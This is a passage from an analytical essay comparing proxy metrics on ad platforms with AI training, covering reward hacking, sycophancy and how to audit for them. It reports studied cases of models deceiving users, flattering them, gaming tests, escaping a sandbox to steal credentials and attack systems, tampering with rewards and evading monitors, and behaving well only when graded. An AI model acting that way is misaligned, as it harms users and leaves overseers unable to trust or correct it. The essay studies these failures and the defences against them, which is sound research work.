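Meta couldn't show every draft to thousands of users during training, so it first built a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two texts will get the higher CTR. It learned from about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that differed only in their main text. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the predicted chance that text 1 beats text 2 is

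1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning. On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Some of the errors probably come from noise in the click data, since Meta included any text that had been shown at least 2,000 times. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.3% and 3.0% and each is shown 2,000 times, the worse one will get more clicks over a quarter of the time.

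Meta then trained the ad writer to maximize

r − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length).

The distance term penalizes the model for writing very differently from how it wrote before this training, and the length term counteracts its tendency to write overly long ads. Even with both penalties, the reward kept rising after the text began to get worse, with irrelevant or repetitive phrases. Jiang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that an AI model earns a high reward in a way its trainers did not want. Meta therefore used a version from before the decline, which it chose using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments.

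For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 U.S. advertisers either the click-trained model or an improved imitation model. Advertisers with the click-trained model had a CTR about 6.7% higher, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. These advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which may explain part of the higher CTR because Meta's software had more versions from which to pick the best performer.

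The experiment measured clicks, showings, and the number of ads and versions that advertisers created. Jiang and colleagues report no measure of whether the ads were accurate, or whether users were satisfied after clicking or bought anything. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for sales, which they considered too rare and noisy to train on. Yet they describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which follows only if enough of the extra visitors buy. The extra two clicks per thousand showings could have come from clearer ads or from bait like A's misleading headline. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, so honest ones could reject false claims, but dishonest ones would have had no reason to.

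### Competing for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did measure deception, but with simulated customers. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to produce more messages like the one the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments.

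The table gives the results for text feedback. The third column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained version exceeded 50%. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or as disinformation.

| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
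| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

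The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of the training, so the trade-off was less neat than the summary makes it look. The 14% rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 23 deceptive pitches to 27 out of 1,024. When El and Zou repeated the check on the untrained model's pitches, the count varied from 18 to 26. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much clearer, from about 17 posts to 49.

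El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models still won more often, and on average misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism in elections by 19%. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and posts encouraging unsafe behavior became slightly less common. Training on an audience's preferences can therefore make a model more deceptive, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience.

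A simulated audience makes it easy to compare a model's pitches for the same products before and after training. It can also show what a model learns when its audience can't check the facts, as when people decide whether to click an ad. The simulation also predicted one real preference quite well. People comparing pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

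But those people only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Nobody received a watch case made of the wrong material, returned it or left a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the deception. One AI model also played all 20 customers, so the writer may partly have learned to write in a style that model tends to pick. El and Zou point out that this objection weakens if AI assistants start shopping for people, because sellers would then be writing for an AI audience.

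### Rewarding a chatbot for hearts

Meta has also tested approval as a reward with real users, who can put a heart on a message from its chatbot, Meta AI. About one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the share of messages that got a heart.

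None of those ten versions had been trained to get hearts. Meta then trained three new ones, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. It tested each on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
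| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The new models learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so in every message, especially when the user's request was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also became more cheerful, which users may have liked.

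Hearts rose as the reward model predicted, so the model still predicted hearts accurately. But the connection between hearts and a useful conversation had weakened, and Meta couldn't have detected this from the model's high correlation with past hearts. The live test measured hearts but not how many users came back, although retention was a main reason for choosing hearts. Han and colleagues found the lower weight a reasonable compromise. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

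### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Its account includes no comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy they caused.

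The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users, so a model that flatters ordinary users could pass them. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was studying related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

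The only warning came from some of the expert testers who try out each model before release. They said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though none of them specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers, and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Users rate an answer before finding out whether the advice was good, so a short test of ratings has much the same weakness as a short test of clicks. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

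On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's impression. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and give feedback.

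Testers may not notice a problem that affects only a few users. Months before the update, Williams and Carroll trained models on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate that 2% while behaving properly with the rest. At that rate, a tester who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would have a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

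### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

Saying "bye" too often is a fairly harmless way to earn a reward. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what happens when a model learns to cheat on many tasks. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 sets of tasks with scoring flaws it could exploit. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training, but the company normally tries to find and fix such flaws.

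The model learned to exploit the scoring, then did worse things in simulated tests that differed from its training. In computer security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole login credentials, and attacked other organizations' systems to get the answers, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorized attack, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

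The model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues report that the problem was very hard to notice in ordinary tests of behavior. They found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Because they deliberately used flawed tasks, the experiment doesn't show how often normal training produces such a model. But the tendency isn't confined to this experiment, since OpenAI reports that several leading models have reasoned explicitly during training about what their grader would reward, without special prompting.

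### Cheating copied from teammates

Models can also learn to cheat from one another after training. In 17 experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

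In the first experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw the record cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

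The models' settings stayed fixed throughout, so the agents were responding to what they had just read rather than to new training. The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second.

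Results varied considerably between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to other work. Still, a test that wrongly accepts one cheat can do more damage when agents read each other's work than when each works alone.

### Ads in chatbots

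Chatbots now carry ads, which gives their developers a financial reason to care about what users click. Google extended ads to the desktop version of its AI-written search summaries in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning money from them at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). By August, ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode were showing ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries in a marketing firm's sample of 50,000 prompts, according to Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026).

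OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads don't influence answers. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. The company labels ads and separates them from the answer. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats and reactions to earlier ads. It doesn't allow ads near subjects such as health or politics, and its more expensive subscriptions have none. In January 2026 it also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Reece doubts that a company earning money from ads can easily avoid optimizing for more ads.

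These promises cover the answers and the time users spend, but OpenAI doesn't specify which data it keeps out of its reward signals. Revenue could also influence a model without being part of the reward. Suppose one version of a chatbot settles a typical question in two messages, while another leaves out details and needs three. If an ad appears after every fourth message, the second version shows 50% more ads per question. A company that released whichever version people used more would favor the second, even if no ad data were used in training. This concern is realistic because OpenAI's A/B tests of new models in 2025 measured usage patterns, among other things. The pledge about time spent should rule out such a choice, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

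Outside tests have mostly examined whether ads or sponsors can sway a model's answers. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports on a test of 12 AI models with 33 medical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labeled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. This suggests that a label offers little protection if the ad is in the model's input when it answers, so the ad has to be kept out of that input. The test did not cover ChatGPT's ad system, which doesn't allow ads near health topics.

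*Just Ask for a Table* tested 12 models whose operator had instructed them to favor sponsored products, and found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations with a short request for a table. This helps users who suspect a recommendation is sponsored, but most people wouldn't know to ask.

There is less data from live products. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), an article from a marketing site, reports that in 88% of cases where an ad appeared beside an answer, the answer didn't cite the advertiser. That fits OpenAI's promise, but confirming it would require knowing how often answers cite the same companies when no ad appears. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) instead examines which users see the ads.

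Asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without ads would be a good test of whether an ad changes the answer beside it. It wouldn't show whether ad revenue had shaped the model's training, because the same model could be answering in both cases. To check that, an auditor would need to see the reward signals and the measures OpenAI used to choose between versions of the model.

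## Which lessons carry over to training capable AI

AI developers, like ad platforms, have to rely on scores that are only roughly right. Most of the recent evidence on how to limit the resulting damage comes from training models on mathematics and programming, where software checks the answers. Researchers in these areas have tried several of the platforms' practices, usually under other names.

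### Discounting an uncertain score

When a platform has little data on an ad, it pulls the ad's estimated click rate toward the average, because a high rate may be luck. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies a similar idea to a reward model. In the experiment, a small language model answers each question up to 512 times, and the reward model picks the answer it scores highest. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers, because each extra answer was another chance for the reward model to score a wrong answer too highly.

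The remedy lowers the score of answers that look unusual. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal calculations on ordinary answers. The worse its prediction for a new answer, the more the method subtracts from that answer's score. This raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%.

On two harder sets of problems, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer got 11.9% and 22.1% right, compared with 10.1% and 11.0% for the discounted score. The reward model was apparently so poor on these problems that it was better not to use it. The experiment also tested discounting only for choosing among finished answers, whereas training can push a model toward whatever the reward model overrates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounted rewards during training and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking,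 but it used grid worlds, toy environments far simpler than a chatbot's work.

Discounting also deals mainly with errors that a model can't learn to exploit, which are the less serious kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that an error's structure matters more than its rate. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, one model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But when a checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", an error that a model can learn to exploit, the share of correct answers was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

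Squashing has the same limit. It corrects for lucky clicks, but a misleading headline gets clicks reliably. A discount for unusual answers would catch the "python" trick only if the answers looked unusual, and one ordinary word may not make them look that way. Developers can use discounting against noise, but they still have to find and fix the flaws a model can exploit.

### Checking later outcomes

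Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because they rated each answer before acting on it. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method that shows raters a simulated outcome first. If a shopping assistant recommends a laptop that can't run the program a buyer needs, the buyer may still rate the friendly answer highly. A rater who has seen the simulated buyer fail to install the program won't rate it highly. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, training on ratings given after the outcome served users better than training on immediate ratings, and users remained satisfied.

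A simulation can only include consequences that a person or model foresees, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss effects that develop over several stages. Measuring real outcomes avoids this problem but takes time. The effect of extra ads on Pandora's listeners took more than a year to level off. A developer that replaces its models every few months would get the results of such a study too late to fix the model it had tested.

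A more practical approach is to train on a quick score day to day and use an occasional slower measurement to decide how much weight to give it, as advertisers can do with credited sales. For a coding agent, the slower measurement could be the share of its changes that engineers undo within three months.

### Keeping an audit outside the reward

Google had its experts review a random sample of ads, including ads that looked harmless. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable audit while training a model. They rewarded the model for medical and scientific answers that satisfied a checklist. One AI model graded the answers for training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded them only for the audit.

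With a weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the checklist points for which the model had newly earned credit. The share the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On a separate medical test, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that didn't show up in the training score. With a strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

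This is good evidence that an outside audit is as useful in AI training as in advertising. But the audit can lose its independence. A developer that releases whichever version the panel likes best starts optimizing for the panel's mistakes too, although choosing among 20 versions exploits those mistakes much less than training on the panel's grades would.

### Re-rating the raters

Automated tests need checking, just as Google's senior experts checked junior reviewers' decisions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers used for years to compare models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best models were then failing about 19% of the full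 set, so faulty tests, rather than limited ability, could explain most of those failures.

Human judgments are harder to check because there may be no agreed right answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an AI model to review part of a dataset in which people had picked the better of two answers, and the model judged 191 of the test labels to be wrong. When two other models reviewed the same pairs, at least two of the three agreed that the label was wrong in only 118 of these cases, and all three agreed in 38. A developer who changed all 191 labels would probably introduce some new mistakes.

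A check that was accurate last year may also no longer work. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. This can happen even if the stronger model wasn't optimized against the checker, because better models make more plausible mistakes. Developers therefore need to repeat the re-rating with each new model.

### Combining signals with different weaknesses

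Developers often average the scores of several AI judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At this correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

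Agreement among the judges is no protection either. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as if long answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. They recommend outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a shared mistake of this kind by also having judges compare answers without the checklist. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the checklist but the original model's when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the checklist mostly rewarded completeness.

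Ad platforms have an advantage over AI developers because clicks, complaints, payment records and business registers come from different sources. AI judges often learn from similar data, so a developer gains more from testing the program by running it, or from having a person use it, than from adding a tenth judge.

### Separating safety decisions from revenue

Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers worked under a limit on how much revenue its actions could cost the company. An AI developer has a similar conflict when it decides whether a profitable model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Safety staff have a formal role in this process, but the leaders who make the decisions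 are also responsible for revenue.

OpenAI has accepted some tradeoffs for safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that new controls would add 20% to computing overhead during development and delay new models. But *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who believe that AI's power is outgrowing human control. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company founded on fear of AI that now has public shareholders and is losing allies in the safety movement. Employees' fears are weaker evidence than a written revenue limit like Meta's, because they don't show which decisions commercial pressure has changed.

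As with scam ads, the remedy is an independent auditor. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. The auditor would need to choose the tests; otherwise the company could prepare for them, as Meta did for the Japanese regulators' searches.

### A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

A company training an agent to write software might reward it when the program passes a set of tests, which are a proxy for working software. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the gap between passing tests and working software can get on 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required.

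Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized test answers. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, since an agent can fail to make two features work together without cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones doesn't by itself prove cheating.

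The company should therefore measure both the gap between visible and hidden test scores and the rate of cheating. The gap shows how far it can trust the visible score, whatever the cause. To measure cheating, reviewers have to read the code. *Countdown-Code* divides the number of confirmed cheats by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. If 400 of 1,000 solutions pass and 60 of those are confirmed cheats, the rate is 15%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 6%, and a model that failed every test would appear never to cheat.

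The company has to keep the hidden tests and the reviewers' grades out of the reward, and it should avoid using them repeatedly to choose between versions of the agent. The agent shouldn't have access to the hidden tests. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), agents can read the scorer in their own workspace and sometimes edit it, so a separate evaluator in an isolated environment recalculates the result on data the agents can't access.

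The company can supplement its reviews with planted traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts a deliberate loophole into each of 89 programming environments, and software records whether the agent uses it. Like decoy ads, the traps are easy to check and give few false alarms, but they only catch the kinds of cheating their designers anticipated. The company should keep the results out of training, or the agent may learn to avoid the traps without becoming more honest.

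The rarer the fault the company wants to find, the larger the audit has to be. If a fault occurs in a share p of episodes (complete attempts at a task), the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault in 1% of episodes, 300 reviews give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table covers rarer faults and reviewers who often fail to recognize the fault.

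| Episodes with the fault | Faults the reviewer recognizes | Chance that 300 reviews reveal it | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 300 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 600 |
| 1% | One in ten | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | All | 3% | 30,000 |
| Any share | None | 0% | No number is enough |

If a reviewer finds no faults in 300 episodes, that shows only that the faults they can recognize probably occur in less than 1% of episodes. An agent that completes a million tasks a month would commit even the rarest fault in the table 100 times in that month. At half an hour per review, one person would need about a month to review 300 episodes and more than seven years to review 30,000.

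The company can review fewer episodes if it knows where a rare fault is likely to occur. Suppose the agent can spend money in 1% of episodes and misuses it in 1% of those. The misuse then occurs in 0.01% of all episodes, so a random audit would need 30,000 reviews. If the company samples only episodes in which the agent could spend money, 300 reviews are enough. It still needs a random sample of the other episodes to look for faults that nobody expects.

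A larger sample doesn't help with faults that reviewers can't see. The company can estimate how many faults reviewers miss by planting known ones in finished programs and counting how many they find. This estimate is probably too low, because somebody at the company already understands the planted faults.

### Where AI training differs from an ad market

Advertisers come to a platform already wanting money, whereas training forms a model's behavior. This partly helps developers, who can retrain a model that cheats, an option platforms don't have with scammers. It also changes which loopholes matter. On an ad platform, a trick that works for one kind of ad can stay profitable for years. A model uses the same parameters for every task, so training on one task affects the others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that this sharing amplifies cheats that work on many tasks and suppresses those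 that work on only a few. The effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model. Developers should therefore first fix the flaws that recur across many of their checkers, even if each case looks minor.

Platforms can also ban advertisers, charge them more or keep their deposits. A model has no money to lose, so publishing a rule does less to deter it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and told some of the agents which results would be valid. Those instructions reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points from a rate above 50%, and one model cheated more often. Warnings from fellow agents worked much better in Vaid's experiments, so instructions can help, but a developer can't rely on them.

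Withdrawing a model is the closest equivalent to banning an advertiser. It stops every copy at once, which no platform can do to scammers, but it may also remove the developer's main product and most of its revenue. Meta was reluctant to lose even advertisers that each brought in only a small part of its revenue.

An ad system can survive many small failures. Bing could let a fraudulent account run for eight hours, shut it down and use the record to catch the next one. Developers can often handle chatbot failures the same way, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days. This approach is riskier for agents that can act on other computers. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models gained access to real organizations during tests. Audits can't help with a failure that must not happen even once. A better precedent is Google's limit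 on the reach of advertisers it doesn't know well. For agents, this would mean granting few permissions until they have a track record.

A capable model may recognize a test, much as a cloaking website recognizes a reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks, the model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader. Platforms respond to cloaking by visiting pages the way customers do. A developer can go further and audit a sample of the model's real work, where there is no test to recognize. This should catch faults that occur in everyday use, but the developer would learn little about how the model would behave given an opportunity that rarely arises there.

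Reviewers may also understand the work less well than the model does. An ad reviewer who doubts an ad for a handbag can order the bag and inspect it, but an engineer reviewing 50,000 lines of code has no similarly simple check. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Training on those verdicts would penalize the model for many correct answers to the hardest problems, where it is most useful.

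Mathematics partly avoids this problem because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof is to follow. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this still takes care. Gupta and Joshi describe benchmarks with statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. The same method doesn't work for a chatbot's advice, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes advice good for the person who asked.

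### The dispute over the precedent

In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Jonathan Stray, Ivan Vendrov and their co-authors argue that recommender systems, the software that picks posts, videos and ads for each user, are an early case of the problem of aligning AI with human values. They describe cases where builders changed real systems to serve values such as well-being, diversity and factual accuracy, and they propose borrowing methods from AI alignment, such as learning values directly from the people affected. A later synthesis, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), collects methods of measurement and design but doesn't attempt a general theory.

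Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argue that recommenders can also serve as a test of alignment methods. Recommenders have billions of users and face constant attack from well-funded opponents, so a method's failures show up quickly and visibly. They guess that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the alignment problem for much more general AI, but say the figure could be 0.1% or 90%. They also warn that success could create false confidence if the methods stop working above some level of capability.

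The platforms' record gives this view some support. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to count watch time too. Clicks fell at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that more users kept coming back in the long run. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop also surveyed random samples of users about particular posts. Such surveys are harder to game than likes or shares because users can't choose to be asked.

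In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects such repairs to stop working eventually. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but not for working out whether he should, because nobody can score that after each attempt. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to displace the ones people care about. For example, police could end up reducing reported crime instead of actual crime.

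Christiano grants that "for a while" people will manage by noticing each problem, improving the proxy and adding restrictions, much as ad platforms have done since 2002. But Christiano worries that the work will become too complex for human reasoning, and that people will hand it to systems that also pursue something measurable. Training could also produce systems that seek influence and behave well only to get it. Efforts to suppress them would work only while the overseers understood more than the systems did. Christiano doesn't regard this as the most likely future, and wrote in the comments that people will probably solve enough of the problem to avoid a catastrophe.

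In the same comments, Carl Shulman objected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as those from Facebook maximizing clicks. If so, the overseers' understanding could improve as the systems they oversee do.

The two sides disagree less about today's systems than about whether people will still be able to tell when a proxy has failed. So far the evidence is mixed. In *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, the opposite of what a simple version of Christiano's argument would predict. But *SpecBench* could measure that gap only because people already knew how the finished programs should behave, and the checker that missed more wrong answers as the model improved fits the argument well.

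A developer could test this directly by hiding 100 known faults in each new model's work and recording how many its reviewers find with their usual AI help. The margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large decline. If the share found fell from one model to the next, or if serious failures came to light in work that had passed audits, those who rely on the precedent should lose confidence in it. If the share held steady over several generations while the models improved greatly, and failures in real use stayed as rare as the audits had estimated, Christiano's side would have reason to expect the platforms' methods to last longer.
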